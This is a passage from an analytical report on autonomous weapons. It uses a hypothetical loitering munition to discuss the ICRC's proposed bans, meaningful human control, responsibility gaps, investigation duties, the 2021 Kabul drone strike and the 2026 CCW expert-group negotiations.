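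More people would help. The study cites a formula by robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who count one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. If each munition counts as a vehicle with one payload, the commander would need three people for one munition, thirteen for six and 201 for a swarm of a hundred. The formula is only a rough guide for weapons like these, but an army that followed it would lose much of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive.

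The army also has to decide what the munition does if it loses the link. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it by jamming. If it continues, supervision ends when the jamming starts, so the commander should set the other limits as if there were no supervisor.

### What the ICRC wants states to agree

The ICRC called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons in May 2021. The *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* argued that the effects of these weapons are difficult to anticipate and limit. The ICRC set out the legal reasoning in a paper first published in October 2025. In 2026 it proposed treaty wording for the final session of the Group of Governmental Experts, which was to begin on 31 August (ICRC, 2026).

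The ICRC wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is a weapon whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The clearest example is a weapon that keeps learning after its release and so may apply force in circumstances its user didn't foresee. The ICRC has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose members can together behave in ways that nobody programmed.

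The munition at the ford is a harder case. Its network doesn't change, and testers can predict its error rate in familiar conditions, but they can't say exactly which features of an image it responds to. Whether people understand it "sufficiently" depends on a standard that the ICRC doesn't quantify.

The other prohibition would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's wording applies to those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and to any whose target profile represents a person. This rule would ban the munition however tightly the commander limited it, even on the empty road behind the enemy's front line.

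The ICRC's main concern about autonomous weapons is the risk to civilians and to fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces might start to use these weapons, and that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify them. A commander can't address this second concern by being careful, because it is about what other people would do with the technology.

All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits. They could attack only military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Limits would also apply to duration, area and scale, and people would have to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them. The 2026 paper asks states to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature that was in earlier drafts of their text.

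Under these restrictions, the commander could not use even an autonomous weapon that attacked only tanks while fifty civilians were at the ford. If the reports about the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia are right, the Russian drone would have broken at least three of them: a propane tank there is not a military objective by nature, civilians were present, and the drone had no antenna through which anyone could call it back.

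The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank and kill a crew nobody had looked at, but would not let it attack one man with a rifle. This distinction would be hard to defend if the ICRC's only concern were dignity, and Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical objections could extend to vehicles and aircraft with people inside. The legal argument supports the distinction better, since a tank usually remains a military objective for as long as the weapon is searching, while a person's status can change within seconds. But a tank crew can also surrender, and a weapon that identified tanks only by shape might destroy theirs with them still inside.

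### The comparison with anti-personnel mines

The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The person who lays a mine doesn't know who will set it off or when. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people is worded much like the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

States tried limits on mines before they tried a ban. As the ICRC recounts, a 1907 treaty required some sea mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them. In 1980, states agreed on restrictions for landmines, and in 1996 they added requirements for fences and monitoring and limits on how long the mines could work. An overwhelming majority of states still considered these restrictions inadequate for mines triggered by people, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those mines. The ban doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines.

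The 1996 rules relied on a boundary, a time limit and measures to keep civilians out, much like the limits at the ford. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that fences, warning signs and other measures to keep civilians away from mines proved ineffective. This is a good reason to doubt limits that depend on soldiers doing extra work during a war.

The comparison with mines has weaknesses, however. A mine can kill someone decades after a war ends, but the munition is gone within half an hour unless it fails to explode. Its classifier also passes over most unarmed people, whereas a mine reacts to anyone heavy enough. An opponent of the ban could therefore conclude from the history of mines only that weapons need reliable time limits.

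The comparison is more convincing as a warning about misuse. When states ban or permit a weapon, the rule covers careless users as well as careful ones. The thirty-minute limit at the ford is a number in the software, so a later owner of the munition could change it to thirty hours.

The ICRC also argues that bans work best when adopted before a weapon is in use, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. Its 2025 paper states that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects, not people. If the unconfirmed reports of drones hunting soldiers near Chasiv Yar are true, it may be too late to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people before it begins.

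### The argument that existing law is enough

Anderson and Waxman would leave these weapons to existing law and to legal reviews of each new system. Someone who agrees with them could argue to the ICRC that a new prohibition is unnecessary if releasing the munition over the road already violates IHL, and that the treaty would forbid a release somewhere else even if present law allows it.

The ICRC partly accepts the first half of this, saying that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But it adds that states disagree about what IHL requires of autonomous weapons, so a treaty would give their armies one clear standard. Reviews are also hard to keep up to date. In the ICRC's view, a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects targets, so an army that retrained its classifier every week might need a new review every week.

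The other half of the dilemma, which is harder for the ICRC, depends on whether better technology could ever reduce the need for human judgement. Boulanin and colleagues found that the experts at their workshop were divided on this too. Both groups still accepted controls on the weapon, the environment and the interaction with humans, so both would presumably set limits at the ford today. They would disagree about whether the limits could be looser for a much better munition in ten years. A permanent ban on targeting people would settle that question now.

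The ICRC's ban could also exclude the more discriminating weapon. Suppose the commander wants to attack twenty people on the empty road behind the enemy's front line, where the enemy jams every link. Sixteen are armed soldiers, two are unarmed medics and two are prisoners. If she shells the road and kills half the people there, two of the four protected people will die on average. If she releases munitions with the same error rates as before, they will flag one of the four in only about one such attack in twenty-five. Under the ban she could not use the munitions, but she could still shell the road if she judged the expected harm proportionate.

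Supporters of the ban can reply that she could wait or send an observer who can see the road, and that if she can't tell prisoners from soldiers, perhaps she shouldn't shell it either. They can also argue that an army which buys munitions for empty roads will soon want to use them on roads between villages. Opponents will answer that armies misuse artillery too, yet nobody proposes to ban it for that reason. The ban would probably lead to some deaths on roads like the empty one and prevent others on roads like the first. Whether it would prevent more deaths than it caused depends on how armies would use such munitions, and there is very little experience to judge that from.

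## Who can answer for the strike afterwards

An army that has released such a munition has to account for what it did, whatever states decide about a ban. Suppose the man on the road was a farmer on his way home, and the long object was a hoe. His family want to know who will answer for his death.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes accountability, which makes someone a fair target for blame or punishment, from answerability, which means being in a position to explain or justify what happened. If the commander took every reasonable care, it would be wrong to punish her, but she would still have to tell the victim's family why she released the munition.

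### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own, which would not be true of someone acting under brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which its users act.

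The tracking condition requires the whole system of people, machines and procedures to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. For example, a system that checks a target for children has to report them if and only if they are there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that did not track wolves, because it relied on the snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

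The commander's reason for attacking was that men with rifles on that road were fighters. The munition dived at a farmer with a hoe just as it would have dived at a fighter with a rifle, so it did not track her reason. She could have improved the tracking without changing the software by using the munition on the empty road behind the enemy's front line, where there were no farmers to hit. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane.

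The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a drunk driver, who can't control his car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. The commander's responsibility likewise traces back to her decision at 19:00, even though she could do nothing at 19:25.

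A strike can meet one condition and fail the other. If the commander knew that the classifier often mistook hoes for rifles, and released the munition hoping that farmers would stay indoors, the strike that killed the farmer meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. She understood the weapon and knew she would have to answer for its use, but the weapon did not respond to the difference she cared about, between a farmer with a hoe and a person with a rifle.

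Suppose a much better munition distinguishes fighters from farmers, turns away from anyone who surrenders, and kills a fighter. Its engineers know its limits but think the army is responsible for how it is used. The commander accepts that responsibility but thinks the munition can't make mistakes. Tracking succeeds, but tracing fails because nobody both understands the munition's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The army has killed a lawful target, but nobody in it can explain why relying on the munition was reasonable.

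Neither condition requires a human to choose each target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Asaro, who wants a human decision shortly before every attack. But they also reject Roorda's argument that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough. A procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that she does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, who listed what a general would need to consider before releasing an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether it can comply with IHL in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. The company commander had one afternoon to consider these questions and may have had nobody to ask.

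### Which reasons the weapon should track

A commander who wanted to kill everyone on the road, including the farmers, could meet both conditions with this munition, because it would respond to her reasons and she would understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they think meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports the objection that tracking should concern normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, rather than the reasons that motivate the user. On that view, the murderous commander's munition is not under meaningful human control. This fits the idea of a justification better, but it oddly implies that someone who is plainly to blame for a massacre lacked control over it.

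The paper also points out that a system can respond perfectly to the reasons closest to it but fail to respond to more distant ones. For example, the munition might follow the commander's settings exactly but not respond to her superiors' reason for sending her company there, which was to protect the villagers.

Kozlovski's own objection is that the relevant reasons may not favour a single choice. Suppose a courier carrying orders for an ambush is walking along the road with his daughter ten metres behind him. Two careful officers could reasonably disagree about whether to strike. Even a perfect machine could not track the right answer if there wasn't one. The army could then explain the strike only by saying that someone had made a choice and stood by it, which seems a good reason for a person to make the choice.

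### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person can control the machine and predict what it will do. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, the maker or user may be unable to do either, and it seems unfair to blame them for the result.

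Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in 2007. He considered the programmer, who may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and the commander, who ordered its use but did not choose whom it attacked. The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it seems to blame either of them. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

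The argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning after its release. The network in the munition over the road was fixed, and the commander chose where and when it would search. Nobody foresaw that it would kill this farmer, but people can be responsible for harming someone they didn't know was there, as drunk drivers are.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises a distinction by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci between four kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed. In the two accountability gaps, moral and public, nobody can explain why something happened, and in an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. If an army closed the culpability gap by assigning the blame to an officer who didn't understand the munition, the victim's family would see her punished but still have no explanation.

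The same paper describes the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a machine takes the blame for failures of the wider organisation. An operator who had ten seconds to approve each target could easily be blamed in this way. Kozlovski discusses a similar problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Arbitrarily declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition, because the responsible person must have the training for the role and the technical means to carry it out.

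### Responsibility for the release

The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the commander is responsible for releasing a weapon she did not understand. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares careless users to a novice archer who shoots without considering his own skill or the conditions. The archer is responsible because he chose to shoot, even though he can't steer the arrow.

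Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot must check the cockpit, and that designers must make this check possible. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders set control directives before deployment, as a way to keep them responsible when a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

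This is a good answer if the commander never asked whether the munition confused hoes with rifles. It is less good if she asked and received a test report that left out farm tools. Whoever wrote or accepted the report may then be responsible. If they were also careful, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem, there may be no one to blame. That also happens with ordinary weapons, but an army has an interest in reaching this conclusion too early.

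### Why nobody may be guilty of a crime

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. The court generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The commander meant to kill fighters. If she honestly believed that only fighters would match the profile, she lacked the required intent, even if her belief was careless.

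Her knowledge of the error rates could change this. On the busy road, about half the people the system flagged were civilians. If she had seen that figure and released one munition after another, she could hardly claim she did not know civilians would die, and a prosecutor could argue that she had directed the attack at civilians and fighters alike. At the ford, where about one in a hundred people flagged was a civilian, this argument would probably fail.

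This gives officers a reason not to ask about error rates. Protocol I partly remedies this, because its grave breaches include attacks on civilians committed "wilfully". Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, this includes recklessness, in which a person accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. A commander who suspected the problem with hoes and chose not to ask might be reckless. If the problem had never occurred to her, she would at most have been negligent. National military law might punish that, but it is not a war crime.

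Command responsibility is of limited help here. It makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A munition is not a subordinate in this sense, and it can't commit a crime. If the company commander deliberately used the munition against farmers, her colonel could be liable for failing to prevent or punish the attack. But if she made an honest mistake, she committed no crime for which the colonel could be liable.

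The state's responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Article 91 of Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A state can breach its duty to take feasible precautions without anyone having criminal intent. If nobody checked whether the commander's two sources were independent, and someone could have done so, the state may have violated Article 57 even though every court would acquit her. The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its own officer released the munition.

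State responsibility still requires a violation. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the error was unforeseeable, the attack may have been lawful, and the state might owe the family nothing under IHL. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts" that would make states answerable for harm caused by autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises her reason, which is that no individual acts with the intent a crime requires. Such a rule could get the family compensation, but the state could pay it without finding out why the man died.

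### When an army has to investigate

States must investigate war crimes that their forces are alleged to have committed. In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights recognised a broader duty under human rights law to investigate when agents of the state kill someone. The most detailed guidance is OHCHR's *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), a manual that legal and forensic experts wrote for the UN's human rights office. Courts and UN bodies have used it as a standard, although it is not a treaty.

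The duties it describes depend on how the death happened. If a police force released the munition, or soldiers did so outside the conduct of hostilities, the state would have to investigate the death even if no one suspected it was unlawful. During hostilities, an army should assess any attack that appears to have caused casualties, including whether it hit the right target. Reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime require a full investigation. Other suspected violations require at least further inquiry.

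For the road strike, the assessment matters most, because at first nobody would have grounds to suspect a mistake. The log records an armed person, and the explosion destroyed the munition that could have provided evidence to the contrary. If the army waits for a complaint, it may never learn about the hoe. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2023) sees good reasons to investigate all civilian harm, even from lawful attacks. It adds that forces that strike remotely must have an effective way to investigate, such as reviewing footage from before and after the strike.

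The ICRC's *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL*, developed with the Geneva Academy, presents 16 guidelines that cover the investigation process, from recording information and identifying incidents to the structure of the investigating bodies. They are meant to clarify the law because states' practice varies widely.

### From the command post to the family

The army should begin investigating the road strike before it knows that anything went wrong. At 19:25 the command post saves its own orders and messages and the munition's last transmissions, and blocks updates to the stored copy of the software. An officer who learns that the dead man may have been a farmer has to report it immediately.

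The case then has to leave the commander's unit, because OHCHR requires investigators to be independent of the suspected perpetrators and of their units and institutions. That should also exclude the office that bought the munition and the company that built it, though investigators will need engineers from both as witnesses. Investigators also need the legal power to compel testimony and the production of evidence, since the company may regard its training data as a trade secret.

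Next, somebody should go to the road to identify the man, recover the object he was carrying and arrange an autopsy. Fragments in the body could show whether the munition hit him directly or hit the fence post behind him. This may be impossible if the enemy holds the road. The army should then record the reason and explain it publicly. Villagers may still be able to send photographs or say where the man had been working.

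Investigators should interview the commander before showing her the image of the hoe or the engineer's reconstruction. Otherwise she may sincerely remember doubts she never had, or reasons she only learned later. They can compare her account with the 19:00 orders and ask each source separately where his report came from. They also have to look for evidence in her favour.

An engineer can use the records to establish how the munition came to strike the man. The investigators then have to test the commander's reasons against what she knew and could have found out. According to OHCHR, they should look for any failure to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of preventing the death, and for policies and systemic failures that contributed to it. Someone should therefore search the records of other strikes for similar mistakes involving hoes, because what looks like bad luck in one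 strike may have happened in others.

OHCHR says the family has a right to learn the truth about the circumstances and causes of a killing. Investigators should keep them informed throughout the investigation, let them provide evidence and suggest lines of inquiry, and allow them a representative at the autopsy. They may know better than anyone why he was on the road after dusk. When the investigation ends, the state should disclose its findings and their factual and legal basis. It may withhold information only where strictly necessary, for example to protect an intelligence source, and never in a way that leads to impunity. So the army could keep the exact threshold secret, but it should tell the family that its software misclassified a hoe as a rifle.

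OHCHR accepts that fighting can make some of these standards impracticable. An army that carries out thousands of strikes a month can't assign a team of forensic experts to each one. But if it can't even assess whether its munitions are hitting the right people, its commanders have much less reason to keep trusting those munitions.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. It didn't involve an autonomous weapon. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes how a team in Qatar wrongly identified an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, as a potential threat and followed his car around the city. People watched him for eight hours before other people decided to strike, so human selection was very thorough in this case, even by the strict standard.

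The first official explanation was wrong. General Hank Taylor told reporters that the strike had "successfully hit the target", which he described as a vehicle known to be an imminent threat from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021). He also mentioned a significant secondary explosion, which would fit a car carrying explosives.

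Less than three weeks later, US Central Command acknowledged that the strike had been a mistake. The defence secretary then ordered a second review from outside the strike planners' chain of command, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the review, and his team interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his finding of "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

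CBS News reports that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed the child at the time. Seven of the dead were children. CIVIC lists them as Faisal, 16; Farzad, 10; Arwin, 7; Benyamin, 6; Malika and Somaya, both 3; and Hayat, 2. The men killed were Ahmadi, his son Zamir, 20, and his cousin Naser, 30.

Said found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls what happened an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". If he is right, a failure can be spread across so many people that none of them is guilty, even when humans select the target. This suggests that autonomous machines are not the only source of responsibility gaps.

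Still, the wrong explanation was easier to correct because a human had selected the target. The army had claimed that this particular man was a threat, and people could check that claim against his job, his movements and the contents of his car. The road commander claims that men with rifles on the road after dusk are fighters. One dead farmer doesn't refute this, because she never said it was true without exception. To show that her reasons were bad, investigators would need to learn who else uses the road, and perhaps who died in other strikes.

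The Kabul inquiry also fell far short of a full public explanation. The Intercept (2021) reports that the public received a one-page summary and that Said did not share specific intelligence. The full report was classified, so outsiders could not test his conclusion that nobody had broken the law. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises his findings as narrow because he repeatedly warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike. This narrowness is a serious weakness if the same methods of identifying people had also led to other strikes.

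Said pointed out that he had weeks to review data that the strike team had to interpret within hours, which helps to excuse the team. An army that releases an autonomous weapon can do much of this slower work beforehand, when it tests the classifier and decides where to allow its use, so it has less excuse for skipping it.

### What each person in the chain has to know

As in Kabul, it would take several people to explain the road strike. The table shows what the person in each post would need to know before the weapon is released so that the army could answer for the farmer's death.

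| Post | What this person must know before the release | What this person can explain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and testers | What the training images contained and when the classifier fails | How a hoe could score 0.91 as a rifle |
| Weapons reviewer | Which conditions the tests covered | Why the army approved the munition, and for what uses |
| Senior commander | The reviewer's restrictions and the training of each unit | Why this company had the munition |
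| Intelligence officer | Where each report came from and how old it was | Why the army thought that men on the road were fighters |
| Company commander | How the munition fails, who uses the road and whether she can recall it | Why she released it there and then |
| Supervisor, if there is one | Which changes would undermine her reasons, and how to stop the attack | Why the attack continued |

This knowledge has to reach the people who need it. In the United States, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the authority that reviews a weapon can restrict its use or approve it with conditions, which can become part of the rules of engagement and practical training. If a tester finds that the classifier mistakes hoes for rifles, the reviewer could forbid its use near farmland, and the commander would learn this in training. If the finding stays in an engineering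 report, the commander will decide about the road without knowing about a danger the army had already found.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends distributed responsibility, which several people share and others can trace and act on. This can't replace the tracing condition, because everyone in the table may have done their own job properly without anyone having judged whether to release this munition over this road. The company commander is best placed to make that judgement because she chooses the place and the time.

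How much the commander must understand is disputed. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether a person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only of how it usually behaves. *Meaningful human control* (2021) found that nobody had yet specified general properties for putting the two conditions into practice. For this decision, the commander needs to know which mistakes the network is likely to make about the people who use this road, and she needs the authority to refuse to release it if nobody can tell her. She doesn't need to know how it calculates its scores, but knowing how it usually behaves isn't enough, because the farmer died in an unusual case.

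## What states have accepted on control and explainability

No treaty yet specifies how much a commander must know about an autonomous munition, or whether a human must select the person it attacks. States have argued about both questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their talks were informal until 2016, when they created the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 they instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what legal form the instrument would take (mandate in United Nations, 2025). Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more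 talks*, 2026). The wording the group adopted therefore shows what the most reluctant states could tolerate, and nearly all the other states may have supported wording that was dropped.

### The dispute over four words

An early draft called for the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 uses none of these four adjectives. It instead calls for states to ensure, through testing, realistic simulations and training, that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". It also calls for interfaces that operators can understand.

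Under the December wording, the army should have taught the commander what the munition could mistake for a rifle. But the wording did not call for a weapon whose decisions an investigator could reconstruct afterwards. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that participants at an online consultation in January 2026 objected that the earlier language was gone.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report on 7 July. The requirement was back by the group's last session, which began on 31 August. Human Rights Watch urged states to preserve all four terms in its statement on the session's second day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

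Delegates debated the clause, which they called paragraph 40(c), on 2 September. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, records their arguments. Mexico welcomed the wording as a basis for meaningful human control and accountability. Peru wanted to keep the references to predictability and reliability and to mention the traceability and explainability of a weapon's effects, to ensure compliance with IHL.

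Ukraine, which uses many weapons with some autonomous functions, supported the existing wording as "ordinary common sense". It argued that any responsible user, and anyone responsible in the chain of command, must want a predictable and reliable system. This helps answer the suspicion that only states without such weapons want these requirements. But Ukraine argued for predictability and reliability, which a commander needs before a strike, and gave no separate argument for the two words that matter most to an investigator.

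Australia could accept "predictable" and "explainable" because they mattered to other delegations, but had difficulty combining terms with separate technical meanings. It wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" because, in its view, a weapon has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects lawful. Singapore agreed, and noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the clause would set.

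A qualifier like "adequately" is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but somebody has to decide what is adequate. About 99% of the people the software flagged at the ford were fighters, compared with about 49% on the busy road. An army could call its munition "adequately predictable" in both places, because testers could forecast both figures.

The United Kingdom made the most detailed objection, saying that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It said "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Since that meaning is closely related to explainability, the United Kingdom suggested using only "explainable", though it would have accepted "traceable" if the text tied it to explainability.

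The British reading of "traceable" is correct in technical usage, but an army could have a plausible account of how its classifier usually works and still have no image from the evening of the strike to check it against. Dropping "traceable" would have removed the property that lets an outsider test the explanation.

The United Kingdom also wanted the system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. That would have covered the commander and the weapon's engineers, but not the farmer's family or a court.

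The next morning the chair presented a compromise. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not think the disputed words were agreed terms of IHL or had a shared interpretation. He kept the words because the paragraph was very important to many other delegations, but added an explanation of what the words required in this context. He also changed the duty to ensure understanding into a duty to ensure that systems "can be understood", reasoning that nobody can easily guarantee that another person understands something.

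Several delegations considered the revised draft close to acceptable. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" and warned against diluting it further. But according to Human Rights Watch, the report the group adopted no longer referred to predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not specify who had these four terms removed. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

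### What survived in the final report

The group adopted the report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets negotiators treat a deadline as not having passed.

In den Bosch summarised the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies measures for exercising them. It also requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", and contains measures on responsibility and accountability.

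The remaining duty is weaker than it sounds, because it can be met as long as somebody understands the munition's effects, even if the classifier's trouble with hoes appears only in an engineering report that the commander never sees. The December wording emphasized guidance and training, so an investigator could more easily have asked why that knowledge never reached her. The chair reasonably objected that an army can train an officer and still not know what she has taken in, but a duty to make sure that she received the test results would have avoided that problem.

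The December draft provides even less for the investigator. It requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may violate IHL. The chair shortened that clause in September to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. So even if an army accepts that it must investigate the road strike, the remaining wording doesn't clearly require it to buy weapons that leave enough evidence to do so.

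Human Rights Watch lists three other losses. The final version no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and it is limited to IHL, whereas earlier versions referred to international law as a whole. The limit matters because it leaves out human rights law, which sets a much stricter test for killing by the police. The December draft called for the responsible chain of command to have due regard for ethical considerations as well as assess legal obligations. Without the reference to ethics, someone who thinks the munition violates a fighter's dignity has less in the text to rely on.

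Still, Human Rights Watch considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, partly because states agreed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. During the last session, it had asked states to put "human" before both nouns. The chair and the Turkish delegation both speak of "control and human judgment", which suggests that states put "human" only before "judgment". A state could then argue that software that keeps the munition within its four kilometres provides the control, as long as a person judged beforehand that this was enough.

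Agreement on these elements also does not make them law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and that every "must" in the text reflects duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading it would have fewer duties than a state that is. It also stated that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. An investigator inside the Turkish armed forces could still obtain both, but a victim's family or a foreign court could not use the report to demand them.

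### Targets that people choose and targets that the system chooses

Before states could agree on rules, they had to agree on which weapons the rules would cover. Paragraph 25 of the report characterises an autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of". In the United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, the chair explains that the weapon's designed purpose or main function is irrelevant. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them. A munition that could strike without approval would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when a commander had assigned an operator to approve each target.

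Missiles that a person fires at a target he has already chosen posed a harder problem. They steer themselves, but few delegations wanted to treat them like weapons that search for their own targets. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation mentioned concerns that excluding these "fire-and-forget" weapons could make the characterisation too narrow. It thought adding "specific" before "group of targets" might make the text more precise.

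The chair then read out an understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets". It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people set only a category and the system decides which objects in it to identify, select and engage, the system is still an autonomous weapon. The table applies his distinction to invented cases.

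| What people determined before the release | Does the weapon count as autonomous? |
|---|---|
| One lorry that an operator marked on the screen | No, a person chose the target |
| Three lorries that a scout found in a yard, with the munition picking one | No, the three are a specific group |
| Any lorry of a certain model on the road | Yes, the model is a category |
| Any person on foot with a long object on the road | Yes, this is the commander's profile |
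| Fifty fighters whom a scout saw at the ford, recognised by their rifles | Unclear |

This distinction helps with explanation as well as definition. The scout who found the three lorries can say what he saw and why he took them for enemy vehicles. His reason is about those particular lorries, even though he didn't choose which one the munition would hit. The commander can explain only why she chose her category.

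The distinction is likely to cause trouble in cases like the last row, where a person identified a particular formation but the munition can recognise its members only as armed people near a ford. A hunter who arrives after the scout has left isn't in the group the scout identified, yet he matches the weapon's description. The better reading is that a group is specific only if the weapon can limit its attacks to the members whom people identified. The chair's statement doesn't settle this, and an army that wanted to avoid the rules could describe almost any category as a formation.

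His understanding also has limited authority. He read it out before the adoption and called the whole paragraph a working characterisation. A weapon that fits this characterisation isn't automatically illegal, and the other paragraphs determine how an army may use it.

### Whether a human has to select each target

In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether complying with IHL always requires human judgement and control during target selection and engagement, or whether people can sometimes exercise them indirectly, before the system selects a target by itself (reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The drafts at that time used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which a delegation could accept whichever answer it preferred.

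The December draft favors indirect control. Its measures assume that nobody will choose each target individually. It recommends restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". It also asks states to ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that either people can deactivate it in time or it destroys or disables itself. The commander could have satisfied all of these measures by setting narrow enough limits and keeping a working radio link, without anyone seeing the man before the strike.

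One measure in that draft might have stopped her. Under it, states should restrict the use of these weapons "to military objects" to reduce harm to civilians. Read literally, this would rule out the munition over the road, because a man on foot is not an object. However, the measure uses the word "should" and aims to protect civilians rather than fighters. It is also much less clear than the explicit ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. Human Rights Watch supported that ban too, but was willing to leave it for later negotiations.

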